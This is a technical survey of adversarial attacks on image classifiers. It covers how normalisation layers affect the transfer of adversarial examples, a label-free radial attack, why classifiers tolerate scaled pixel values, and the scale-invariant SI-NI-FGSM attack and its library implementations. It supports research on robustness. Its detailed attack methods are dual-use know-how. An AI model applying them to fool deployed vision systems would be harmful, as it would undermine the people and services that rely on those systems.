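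Artificial datasets give more direct evidence. In one, Benz and colleagues perturbed each image towards a random class and labelled it with that class, so that only non-robust features predicted the label. A ResNet-18 with batch normalisation began to learn the task after about 25 epochs, while the same network without it stayed at chance accuracy. In another dataset, the robust features pointed to one class and the non-robust features to a different one. The network with batch normalisation first followed the robust features, reaching about 80% accuracy when scored against the classes they pointed to, and later switched to the non-robust ones. The network without batch normalisation followed the robust features throughout.

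Networks without normalisation are generally harder to train, so the failure on the first dataset may partly reflect poor optimisation. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects may be the same problem. However, they found that a residual network trained with Fixup reached almost the same clean accuracy as a batch-normalised one and kept a steadier input gradient.

### Surrogates without normalisation

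Galloway and colleagues generated adversarial examples on two versions of VGG-11 and tested them on deeper VGG networks. The figures are the target networks' accuracy on 2,048 ImageNet images, so lower means a stronger attack. "BN" marks targets with batch normalisation.

| Surrogate | VGG-13 | VGG-13 BN | VGG-16 | VGG-16 BN | VGG-19 | VGG-19 BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 without BN | 37.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 53.8 |
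| VGG-11 with BN | 58.2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 58.7 |

The plain surrogate is better against every target, by 16.5 to 20.4 points against plain targets but only 2.1 to 4.9 points against batch-normalised ones. The table also helps to rule out gradient masking in the plain networks. If misleading gradients were protecting them from white-box attacks, examples from another model should lower their accuracy more than white-box attacks do. But the white-box attack left the plain VGG-11 with 1.2% accuracy, while examples from its batch-normalised version left it with 58.8%.

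Benz and colleagues found larger gains with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They report that removing batch normalisation raised I-FGSM's average success rate on ImageNet from 74.2% to 90.3%, but this average includes the standard ResNet-50, which the normalised surrogate attacks with its own gradients. Over the other five targets, the average rose from 69.1% to 88.7%, with the biggest gain against Inception v3 (34.2% to 72.1%). The paper doesn't state the budget for these tests, so the rates can't be compared with those in other papers.

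An adversarially trained ResNet-50 that kept its batch normalisation did even better, at about 97% over the same five targets, so removing normalisation is only one way to get a good surrogate. Stopping training early also helped, as Gubri and colleagues and *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) also found.

These findings are in tension with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which attributes transfer to non-robust features that different networks share. If so, attacks made on a surrogate that relies heavily on such features might transfer well. Both claims could hold if a normalised surrogate also uses many non-robust features that its targets do not share, but Benz and colleagues did not test this.

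### Mixing normalisation layers as a defence

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022; not the team behind the momentum attack) tried to use the poor transfer of adversarial examples between normalisation layers as a defence in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with different normalisation layers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on adversarial examples made against one another. Accuracy was around 50% under white-box attack but around 70% in most of the transfer tests.

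Their theoretical explanation starts with how a gradient g passes backwards through a normalisation layer. Take a group of G activations with standard deviation σ, and let Ŷ be their normalised values. The squared length of the gradient that comes out is

$$\text{batch: } \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\lVert g\rVert^2, \qquad \text{group: } \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\lVert g\rVert^2 - \frac{\langle \mathbf{1},g\rangle^2}{G} - \frac{\langle g,\hat{Y}\rangle^2}{G}\right)$$

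The formula for batch normalisation uses stored statistics. Group, layer and instance normalisation cancel the effect of adding a constant to all the activations or multiplying them all by a constant, so they remove the two parts of the gradient that correspond to these changes.

Dong, Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound on transfer that falls as the gradient and curvature shrink. The bound assumes that the two networks have the same weights, which separately trained networks do not. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee less transfer, and Benz and colleagues found that their smoother surrogates transferred better.

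Random normalisation aggregation is a defence that keeps both a batch and an instance normalisation layer at each position and picks one at random every time the network runs. With 20 positions, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible paths through the network. During training, the defender computes adversarial examples on one random path and trains another path on them. An attacker who follows the gradient of one path will almost always face a different one when the network next runs.

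| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 81.84 | 52.16 | 47.69 |
| Random batch or instance normalisation | 84.29 | 60.69 | 65.61 |

The AutoAttack column is suspicious because the random network appears to resist AutoAttack better than PGD, even though AutoAttack is the stronger test and lowers the accuracy of every fixed network in the paper further than PGD does. Another standard attack, by Carlini and Wagner, left the random network at 84.45%, slightly above its clean accuracy. These attacks probably failed because the random choices disrupted them.

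Attacks on randomised defences commonly use expectation over transformation, which averages the loss or logits over many random draws before computing the gradient. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) used 80 draws. Dong, Chen and colleagues show that adversarial examples transfer poorly between two random paths, but an attacker who averages over paths could do much better. They report no such attack in their main paper. This is a concern because an earlier defence that randomised the input failed against strong white-box attacks, as *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes.

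### The radial attack

Most attacks need a label to define the loss, but the attack in *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks* (Ghose, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses no label and only about the first three quarters of the network. Before applying its learned scale γ and shift β, batch normalisation gives each of d features a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, so the expected squared length of an image's feature vector z is d. If this length varies little between images, all the vectors lie near a sphere of radius √d, where the point least similar to z is −z.

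The attack tries to turn the features away from their original direction z₀. The angle between z₀ and the current features z_t is the obvious quantity to increase, but its gradient is zero at the start, when the two coincide. The attack therefore has two stages:

1. For 20 steps it changes the image so as to shrink the length of z_t, which moves the features roughly along the radius towards the centre. The movement is never exactly radial, so the direction changes slightly.
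2. For another 20 steps it lowers the cosine of the angle, (z₀·z_t)/(‖z₀‖‖z_t‖).

Each step averages the gradient signs from the last two accessible blocks and keeps the perturbation within the budget. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 0.06 in normalised units, about 3.4/255.

| Network | Normalisation | Clean | FGSM | Radial attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | batch | 76.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
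| ResNet-50 with Fixup | none | 72.9 | 3.6 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | batch | 83.8 | 38.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | layer | 81.1 | 40.2 | 26.8 | 13.5 |

The attack barely works on models without batch normalisation, though FGSM and PGD still do. It also works after fine-tuning. Ghose and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to CIFAR-100 by training only the last group of blocks and a new classifier, and the attack cut the model's accuracy to 2.3% at a budget of 0.03. FGSM, which used the label and the whole network, cut it to 29.3%. Publishing a model's early layers can therefore expose systems built on them to attack.

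Aiming the attack at the layer just before batch normalisation weakened it by only 3 to 4 points at a budget of 0.03. This suggests that the attack depends more on how the network was trained than on the exact geometry of the normalised features. The first stage also needs features whose length can shrink. Batch normalisation with stored statistics allows this because it does not normalise each image separately. But layer normalisation scales every image's features to length √d before applying γ and β, so the first stage would have no gradient at that point. The sphere argument therefore cannot be applied unchanged to the vision transformer, although the attack partly works there.

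### Competing explanations

Galloway and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation distorts the distances between inputs, and cite a proof that stacking many such layers makes gradients explode. But they also found that a single layer was enough to make a network highly vulnerable, so an effect that builds up with depth can't fully explain the vulnerability.

*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the vulnerability to batch normalisation's stored statistics, whose use assumes that test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Layer, instance and group normalisation also increase vulnerability but store no statistics, which suggests that stored statistics are not the main cause.

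Another explanation concerns the margin, which measures how far training points lie from the decision boundary. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, studied a linear classifier on centred data with labels y = ±1:

$$f(x) = \gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i)^2}}$$

Without batch normalisation, gradient descent on separable data tends towards the boundary with the largest distance to the nearest point. Cao and colleagues proved that with batch normalisation, gradient descent tends towards a boundary that gives every training point the same margin, if one exists. This is because, if we leave out γ, the squares of the normalised margins always average 1, so the smallest margin cannot exceed 1 and reaches 1 only when all are equal.

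Suppose the positive class contains the points (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the negative class contains their mirror images (−1, −1) and (−3, −1). The batch-normalised classifier has the equal-margin solution w = (0, 1), which puts every point at distance 1 from the boundary. The maximum-margin solution is w = (1, 1), and its nearest points are 1.41 away. A smaller perturbation can therefore fool the batch-normalised classifier.

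Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that very long training, or optimisers that use second derivatives, made ordinary networks much more robust without adversarial training. Batch normalisation hindered these gains, and they attribute this to the difference in margins. The proof by Cao and colleagues covers only linear models and a simple linear convolutional network, so applying it to deep classifiers is conjecture.

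### Whether scale invariance is responsible

The equal margins come from dividing by the spread of the outputs over the training data, not from scale invariance alone. The formula for f gives the same output if w doubles, but dividing by the ordinary length of w would also remove its scale, and maximising the smallest margin would then give the usual maximum-margin solution.

At test time, a trained batch-normalisation layer is a fixed linear function, so one can merge it into the weights before it. The merged network has no normalisation and no scale-invariant weights, but it makes the same predictions and has the same input gradients as the original. It is therefore exactly as vulnerable and equally good as a surrogate, so any effect of batch normalisation must come from training.

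Results from adversarial training support the same conclusion. Adversarial training preserves scale invariance, but Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation had no effect on robust accuracy when training used only adversarial images. Dong, Chen and colleagues compared five fixed layers in adversarially trained networks and found batch normalisation the most robust. On ResNet-18, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.7%, compared with 41.5% for layer normalisation and 38.3% for instance normalisation.

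Scale invariance of the weights could still matter indirectly, because it changes the effective learning rate and the role of weight decay. Testing this would require a network whose weights are scale-invariant but whose layers use no activation statistics, for example one that divides each weight vector by its length. The comparisons above don't include such a network, but they do support the broader claim that normalisation changes what a network learns. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) also supports this claim, reporting that all four types of normalisation made residual networks memorise more wrong labels on CIFAR-10.

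### Layer-normalised transformers

Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, and recent work on transfer includes them as both surrogates and targets. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reached a 71.3% success rate against ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-50 surrogate, 21.8 points above the best earlier method. Its best surrogate was VGG-16, with an average success rate of 98.4%, which the paper attributes to VGG's simple, generic features. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) suggests that transformer surrogates behave differently from convolutional ones because the two architectures extract information differently.

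Two other papers modify transformer surrogates to improve transfer. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) randomly varies the operations in the attention and feed-forward blocks, and *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) adjusts attention maps and token embeddings. Neither isolates layer normalisation, and transformers differ from convolutional networks in many other ways, so these results cannot show how much the normalisation matters.

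Recent transformers have used several alternatives to layer normalisation. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced it with the function tanh(αx), applied to each activation separately. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, used a similar function and reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.3% for layer normalisation. Neither function is scale-invariant. *ViT-5* (2026) uses RMSNorm, which divides by the overall size of the activations but doesn't subtract their mean, and gained about 0.2 points from the change. Attacking otherwise identical transformers that use layer normalisation, RMSNorm or one of these functions would separate the effect of scale invariance from that of subtracting the mean.

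## Why classifiers tolerate scaled pixel values

Many image classifiers still classify a photograph correctly after every pixel value is halved or quartered. Their usual architecture does not guarantee this. The available measurements suggest that the tolerance comes mostly from training, but they provide little evidence about images already altered by an attack.

### The test by Lin and colleagues

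SIM, the transfer attack that averages gradients over pixel-scaled copies, assumes that scaling barely changes a classifier's loss. Lin and colleagues call a transformation T loss-preserving if

$$J(T(x), y) \approx J(x, y)$$

for every input x with true class y, where J is the cross-entropy loss. To find out whether pixel scaling qualifies, they took 1,000 ImageNet images and multiplied the pixel values by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0. They ran the results through four convolutional networks (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-101) and averaged the loss at each scale. The average stayed nearly flat from 0.1 to 1.3, so they assume that the property holds in that range.

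The definition requires only approximate equality. If J(sx, y) = J(x, y) held exactly for all images near x, both sides would have the same gradient with respect to x, and a scaled copy would give an attacker no new information. SIM needs copies with similar loss but different gradients, and the test measured only the loss. The definition also covers every input, whereas an average over 1,000 images can stay flat while the loss rises for some of them and falls for others.

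Lin and colleagues say that they do not know why the property exists. They guess that batch normalisation may be responsible.

### Checking the batch-normalisation guess

The following derivation from the layer formulas is not in Lin and colleagues' paper. Multiplying an input by s has the same effect on a linear layer without a bias as multiplying the layer's weights by s, because w·(sx) = (sw)·x. The results on weight rescaling therefore carry over to the first layer of the network.

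An attacker normally runs the surrogate in test mode, where batch normalisation uses stored statistics, so the factor s does not cancel. Training mode hardly helps, because the layer then computes its statistics over the whole batch, and s cancels only if it is the same for every image.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Exploiting Invariance in Training Deep Neural Networks*. Taking statistics from each image separately makes a network scale-invariant, but taking them over many images doesn't. They worry about object detection, where a network could draw a larger box around an object just because the picture is brighter.

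| Start of the network | Effect of multiplying its input by s |
|---|---|
| Convolution, then batch normalisation with stored statistics | the output changes |
| Convolution without a bias, then layer or group normalisation | none, apart from the constant δ |
| Convolution with or without a bias, then instance normalisation | none, apart from the constant δ |
| ReLU network with no biases and no normalisation | every logit is s times as large |

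Layer and group normalisation cancel the scale factor s only if the layers before them add no bias. A bias stays the same size when the image is scaled down, and these methods do not remove it, whereas instance normalisation does. If the first normalisation layer cancels s and no shortcut connection bypasses it, every later layer receives the same values as it would for the unscaled image.

Scaling the logits, the last row of the table, leaves the predicted class unchanged but changes the loss far too much to explain why classifiers tolerate scaled pixel values. If a network with 1,000 classes gives the true class a logit 20 above all the others, which are equal, halving the logits raises the cross-entropy loss from about 0.000002 to 0.044.

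| Scale s | Gap between the true class and the rest | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.000002 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4.91 |

Even with a gap as large as 20, the loss rises to almost 5 at the scale where Lin and colleagues found it nearly unchanged, so their networks must behave differently from this one.

The flat part of the curve must also end somewhere below 0.1. At s = 0 every photograph becomes the same blank picture, so the network gives all of them the same probabilities. If the photographs cover the 1,000 classes evenly, the average loss is then at least log 1000, about 6.9. The loss could stay flat as s approaches zero only if the network cancelled s exactly, which δ prevents.

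### Fading to black or to grey

The effect of multiplying pixel values depends on which numbers represent black and white. If black is 0 and white is 1, smaller scales darken the image. If black is −1 and white is 1, zero is middle grey, so smaller scales fade the image towards grey.

The published code for the Diverse Input Method, *attack.py*, loads images for Inception v3 in the range from −1 to 1 and runs the network in test mode. The scripts released for SIM are also written in TensorFlow for Inception v3 and adapt the code of the momentum attack, so they probably use the same range. If so, the scaled copies in the original attack are greyer, and calling them darker is misleading. Two later versions of the attack use images between 0 and 1 instead. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, divides them by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 by default, and ARES, another library, also divides them by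 powers of two.

On the 0-to-1 scale, the two operations are

$$\text{towards black: } x \to sx, \qquad \text{towards grey: } x \to sx + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

At s = 1/4, two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.2 and 0.1 when faded to black, and 0.575 and 0.475 when faded to grey. Either way, the difference between the pixels shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, but their average brightness is 0.15 after fading to black and 0.525 after fading to grey. At s = 1/16, all of an image's values lie between 0 and 0.06 when it is faded to black, and between 0.47 and 0.53 when it is faded to grey.

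The pixel range also affects the derivation. Let u be the image in the range from −1 to 1, the input range for Inception v3. A grey-fading copy enters the network as su, while a black-fading copy enters as su − (1 − s), which is shifted as well as scaled. Instance normalisation after the first convolution would remove this shift too, except near the image borders, but layer normalisation generally would not.

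A flat loss under one kind of fading is therefore weak evidence of a flat loss under the other. Wang, Ying and colleagues found in *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method* (2023) that SIM performs worse when it uses too many copies. They blame the smallest scales, which make the image nearly black, and propose a lower bound on the scale. This fits the argument that tolerance must break down near zero, though they inferred the cause from success rates. The default in Torchattacks includes a copy at 1/16 scale, which is below the smallest scale that Lin and colleagues tested.

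### Training explains more than architecture

Fading an image to grey is the same as lowering its contrast, and researchers who compare computer vision with human vision have measured its effect on classifiers. In *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019) used the grey-fading formula above, with s as the contrast level, to test thirteen pre-trained convolutional networks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the five networks that they later trained further. The last column shows accuracy at 5% contrast after this training.

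| Network | 100% contrast | 50% | 15% | 5% | 5%, after contrast training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 77 | 77 | 74 | 49 | 75 |
| NASNetMobile | 73 | 73 | 66 | 27 | 70 |
| VGG-16 | 70 | 69 | 53 | 15 | 65 |
| ResNet-50 | 74 | 69 | 40 | 7 | 71 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71 | 68 | 38 | 5 | 66 |

The Inception v3 row broadly agrees with Lin and colleagues, although the model's accuracy must already be a few points below normal at a scale of 0.1. The table is also evidence against batch normalisation as the cause of this tolerance. The original VGG-16 has no normalisation layers, yet it keeps about three quarters of its accuracy at 15% contrast, while ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, which both have batch normalisation, keep only a little over half.

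*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) reports similar evidence from an earlier test of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, none of which uses batch normalisation. The networks sorted images into 16 categories as the contrast was lowered in steps. VGG-16 was the most tolerant, and at 1% contrast it was still right 17.5% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. As contrast fell, all three networks gave more and more of their answers from just a few categories. One would expect this if the output approaches a constant as the image becomes blank.

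The pre-trained networks differ not only in their layers but also in things such as the optimiser, the length of training and the data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner therefore trained Inception v3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 from scratch under identical conditions, for ten epochs and without the usual augmentation, and the large difference between Inception v3 and ResNet-50 disappeared. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser did somewhat better at low contrast than those trained with SGD. By far the largest effect came from varying the contrast of the training images at random between 1% and 100%. Networks trained this way kept their full accuracy down to 5% contrast and about half of it at 1%.

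Existing networks can acquire the same tolerance quickly. Five more epochs of training on images with random contrast raised ResNet-50's accuracy at 5% contrast from 7% to 71%, without lowering its accuracy on normal images. The old and new weights had a correlation above 99.9%, and such a small change is evidence against the idea that the type of layer determines tolerance.

Architecture may still play a small part. *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (2018), earlier work by the same two researchers, compared activations in the first five convolutional layers at eleven contrast levels. In the more tolerant networks, such as VGG and Inception, one of the low layers kept much of the change in contrast from reaching later layers. The researchers attributed this to having several convolutions before the first max-pooling layer, which shrinks the feature maps. In the controlled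 comparison of 2019, that arrangement gave only a slight advantage.

Ordinary training could produce the tolerance to scaling that Lin and colleagues measured, because ImageNet training procedures often vary brightness and contrast at random, and photographs themselves vary in exposure. Different augmentation could also explain why their ResNet-101 tolerated a scale of 0.1 while the ResNet-50 in the table did badly at 0.15, but neither study compared how these networks were trained. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about resizing images in *S4ST*. They argue that neither convolutional networks nor vision transformers have built-in invariance to object size, and that the tolerance they show comes from data and augmentation.

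Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's results do not settle how contrast training affects the classification of images faded to black. Their closest test multiplied two of the three colour channels by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, which darkens the image but also tints it. After contrast training, Inception v3 and ResNet-50 did significantly better on these images, while VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and NASNetMobile showed no significant change.

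### Images under attack

Lin and colleagues used images that their networks classified almost entirely correctly. The loss on such images starts close to zero and can stay there while the logits change a great deal. In the example with a gap of 20, halving every logit raises the loss by only 0.04, which would be hard to see on a graph whose axis runs to several units. A flat curve near zero therefore shows that the networks remain confident, but not that they process the scaled image in nearly the same way.

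After the first few steps of an attack, the surrogate usually misclassifies the image and the loss is large. Scaling the image also scales the perturbation, so a change of 16/255 becomes 2/255 in a copy at one eighth. If the surrogate were exactly scale-invariant, the copy would remain just as adversarial. With approximate invariance, the copy might return to the correct class, stay misclassified or move to a third class. Plotting each finished adversarial example's loss against the scale would help show which happens. None of the measurements above does this, so they support the loss-preserving property only at the attack's starting point.

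They also leave out vision transformers, since every network in them is convolutional. Layer normalisation might seem to make transformers scale-invariant, but the algebra suggests otherwise. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector with a linear map, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. If the input is multiplied by s, the vector for a patch becomes

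$$s\,Ex + b + p$$

where E is the linear map, b its bias and p the position vector. Only the first term shrinks. If the image content is at first twice as large as the position vector, at s = 1/8 it is only a quarter as large. Layer normalisation then rescales the whole sum, so it cannot restore the original proportions. A transformer's tolerance of scaled pixels would therefore also have to come from training, and its size could differ from that of the Inception networks on which Lin and colleagues based their range.

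## Averaging gradients over pixel-scaled copies

At each step, SIM divides the image's pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, computes a gradient for each of the five copies on a single surrogate model, and moves the image along the average gradient. Lin and colleagues combined SIM with Nesterov momentum, a look-ahead rule from optimisation, and named the full attack SI-NI-FGSM.

### The algorithm

The attack starts at the clean image with an accumulated gradient g₀ of zero. At step t it first looks ahead by moving a temporary copy of the image along the accumulated gradient, where α is the step size and μ the decay factor:

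$$x^{nes}_t = x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot g_t$$

It then makes m copies of this temporary image, each half as bright as the one before, and averages the gradients of the loss over them:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \nabla_x J\big(x^{nes}_t/2^i,\; y\big)$$

The rest of the update follows MI-FGSM, with this average in place of the single gradient. The sign step starts from the current image rather than the look-ahead point, and clipping keeps the result within the perturbation budget.

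The budget applies only to the unscaled image, and the attack discards the scaled copies after each step. Many later papers leave out the look-ahead and use "SIM" for the version with ordinary momentum.

Lin and colleagues set m = 5. Their objective function sums from i = 0 to m, which would give six copies, but their algorithm stops at m − 1, which gives five. The smallest scale is therefore 1/16, which is outside the range where they measured the loss.

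Their settings contain another mismatch. They give a budget of 16 and a step size of 1.6 (both in 8-bit units) with 16 steps, but dividing the budget by the number of steps gives a step size of 1. At 1.6, a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after ten steps, and clipping cancels the other six. The most likely explanation is that they ran ten steps. *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021), an extension of SIM that shares a co-author with the original paper, uses ten steps of 1.6.

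### One step with two pixel values

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, 204 and 102, and the attacker uses three copies. The gradients in the table are invented for illustration. The third column is the gradient with respect to the copy's own pixels. The last column is the gradient with respect to the unscaled image, which by the chain rule is the third column multiplied by 1/2^i.

| Copy | Pixel values | Gradient with respect to the copy | Gradient with respect to the image |
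|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | (204, 102) | (0.6, −0.2) | (0.6, −0.2) |
| i = 1 | (102, 51) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (−0.1, 0.2) |
| i = 2 | (51, 25.5) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (−0.2, 0.1) |
| Sum | | (−0.4, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.1) |

The average in the last column is (0.1, 0.033). Dividing it by its ℓ₁ norm gives (0.75, 0.25), which is also g₁ because g₀ is zero. Both signs are positive, so a step of 1.6 moves the image to (205.6, 103.6). MI-FGSM would have used only the first row and moved the second value down to 100.4.

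At the next step, the look-ahead point is (205.6 + 1.6 × 0.75, 103.6 + 1.6 × 0.25) = (206.8, 104.0). The attack scales this point to make the new copies. If the normalised average gradient of these copies is (−0.9, 0.1), the accumulated gradient becomes (−0.15, 0.35). The image then moves from (205.6, 103.6) to (204.0, 105.2), returning the first value to its starting point.

### The size of the look-ahead

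The look-ahead is a visible fraction of a step in a two-value image, but in a real image its size depends on how the attacker normalises the gradient. Inception v3 takes 299 × 299 colour images, which have 268,203 values. Dividing the gradient by its ℓ₁ norm makes its absolute values sum to 1, so they average about 0.000004. The first look-ahead then shifts a pixel by about 0.000006 of an 8-bit step on average. Even if every gradient agreed, the average shift would be below 0.0001 at the tenth iteration. With ℓ₁ normalisation, SI-NI-FGSM therefore takes practically the same steps as it would without the look-ahead.

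Torchattacks divides by the mean absolute value instead of the ℓ₁ norm, which multiplies the accumulated gradient by the number of pixel values, 268,203 here. This does not change the sign step, but it lengthens the look-ahead by the same factor. The first look-ahead then shifts pixel values by a full step on average, and later shifts can be several times larger. The library does not clip the look-ahead point, so it can lie outside the budget and even outside the valid pixel range. ARES uses the true ℓ₁ norm, so its attack of the same name has almost no look-ahead.

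### Resizing, smoothing and cost

Lin and colleagues also combined SI-NI-FGSM with two other transfer methods. The Diverse Input Method randomly resizes and pads each copy just before it enters the surrogate. The Translation-Invariant Method smooths the average gradient by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, which approximates averaging the gradient over slightly shifted images. Wang, He and colleagues use a 7 × 7 Gaussian kernel for this smoothing. The smoothed gradient then goes through the usual normalisation and momentum steps.

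Neither addition requires more gradients, whereas scaling multiplies their number by m. With ten steps, MI-FGSM needs 10 gradients per image, and SIM with m = 5 needs 50. An attacker can process the five copies as one batch to save time, but the amount of computation stays the same.

### Scaled copies as extra models

Lin and colleagues justify the method by comparing an attack to training. An adversarial example computed on too few surrogates overfits to them, just as a network overfits when it is trained on too few images. Training on altered images reduces overfitting, and attacking several surrogates at once improves transfer. Because training more surrogates takes a lot of computation, they propose deriving them from one network f. If a transformation T preserves the loss, they treat f(T(x)) as a new model, and they call this model augmentation.

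For the half-scale copy, the new model is the same network with its first-layer weights halved and its biases unchanged. The five "models" in SIM therefore differ only in a constant that scales the first layer's weights. They are much more alike than five separately trained networks, and the perturbation can still overfit to what they share.

Results from Wang, He and colleagues suggest that scaled copies are not as useful as additional surrogate models. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, SIM succeeded at most 56.3% of the time with any one of four surrogates, but 78.8% of the time when it attacked all four together. Adding real models should have helped less if scaled copies were as good.

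If the surrogate were exactly scale-invariant, every scaled copy would give the same gradient, so any benefit from SIM must come from departures from invariance. Even when the loss is nearly the same on every copy, the gradients can differ greatly. Suppose the surrogate gives the true class a probability of 0.999 on the original image and 0.9 on the half-scale copy. The cross-entropy losses are 0.001 and 0.105, both close to zero. But the gradient of the loss includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class, and this factor is 0.001 for the original and 0.1 for the copy. If the logits have similar gradients at both inputs, the copy's gradient is about 50 times larger, after including the chain-rule factor of 1/2. The scaled-down copies may therefore supply most of the direction in the first steps of an attack.

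### How much each copy counts

The chain rule determines how the copies combine:

$$\nabla_x J(x/2^i, y) = \frac{1}{2^i}\,(\nabla J)(x/2^i, y)$$

where the gradient on the right is with respect to the copy's own pixels. The effect of the factor depends on how that gradient changes as the image fades. Exact invariance would make it 16 times longer at scale 1/16, by the same algebra that lengthens weight gradients when weights shrink. The table gives each copy's share of the total length for this case and for a gradient whose length does not change, with and without the factor.

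| Length of the gradient at a copy with scale s | Shares with the factor (%), scales 1 to 1/16 | Shares without the factor (%), scales 1 to 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| the same at every scale | 52, 26, 13, 6, 3 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| proportional to 1/s (exact invariance) | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 3, 6, 13, 26, 52 |

In either case, leaving out the factor shifts influence towards the faintest copies. It can also change the direction of a step. In the example with two pixel values, the sum without the factor is (−0.4, 0.6), so the first value would fall to 202.4 instead of rising to 205.6.

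Published versions of the attack differ in whether they include this factor. Lin and colleagues write the gradient with respect to the unscaled image, which includes it. Torchattacks also includes it, since it differentiates with respect to the current adversarial image. ARES omits it because it differentiates with respect to each scaled copy and adds up the results. ARES also uses only 1 copy by default, so a user who doesn't change the setting runs the attack with no scaling.

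| Version | Budget | Steps | Step size | Copies | Factor 1/2^i | Gradient divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 16 | 16 | 1.6 | 5 | included | ℓ₁ norm |
| Torchattacks, defaults | 8 | 10 | 2 | 5 | included | mean absolute value |
| ARES, defaults | 4 | 20 | 1 | 1 | omitted | ℓ₁ norm |

The budgets and step sizes are in 8-bit units. A benchmark that runs SI-NI-FGSM from one of these libraries may therefore test something quite different from the published algorithm.

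### Why more copies can lower success

In tests with Inception v3 as the surrogate and five other networks as targets, SIM's success began to decline after about five copies. Wang, Ying and colleagues blame the faintest copies. With ten copies (m = 10), half have scales of 1/32 or less, and in the last one a white pixel has a value of only 0.5 out of 255. The decline suggests that not every copy acts as a useful new model, because adding useful models should help, or at least do no harm.

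The chain rule complicates this explanation. As an image fades to black, the gradient at the copy approaches the gradient at a blank image, which is the same for every photograph with a given label and so contains no information about the picture. But if the attack includes the chain-rule factor 1/2^i, the last five of ten copies have a combined weight of only 0.06, compared with 1 for the original, and could weaken the attack much only if the gradient were very large near black. If the attack omits the factor, each of these gradients has the same weight as the original's, which could explain a decline. Wang, Ying and colleagues include the factor in their formula for SIM but omit it in the algorithm for their own attack, so their SIM runs could have used either version.

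Results in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) fit this reading. The researchers ran SIM with 32 copies, the smallest scaled by about one two-billionth. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, their success rates on five of the six other networks were within 1 point of those that Wang, He and colleagues reported for five copies, and their rate on the sixth was 4 points higher. The two papers used different samples of images, but their results for plain MI-FGSM also agree to within 1 point. The 27 extra copies therefore made almost no difference, as one would expect if the factor was included.

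### Uniform scales between two bounds

Wang, Ying and colleagues first considered adding a lower bound L and an upper bound H to SIM's formula, which gives a scale of L + (H − L)/2^i. With many copies, however, most of the scales would crowd together just above L and produce nearly the same gradient. They therefore spaced the scales evenly:

$$U_i(x) = \left(L + i \cdot \frac{H-L}{m-1}\right) x, \qquad i = 0, \ldots, m-1$$

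With L = 0.1, H = 0.75 and m = 5, the scales are about 0.10, 0.26, 0.43, 0.59 and 0.75, all within the range where Lin and colleagues found a flat loss. With up to five copies, this uniform-scale method did about as well as SIM. With more copies, its success kept rising while SIM's fell.

None of these scales is 1, so the attack never uses the gradient of the unscaled image. When Wang, Ying and colleagues varied H between 0.5 and 1, most values gave similar results, but H = 1 did worse. They suggest that the unscaled gradient overfits to the surrogate. This supports the argument that SIM benefits from the surrogate not being exactly scale-invariant, since only the unscaled copy reproduces the surrogate exactly.

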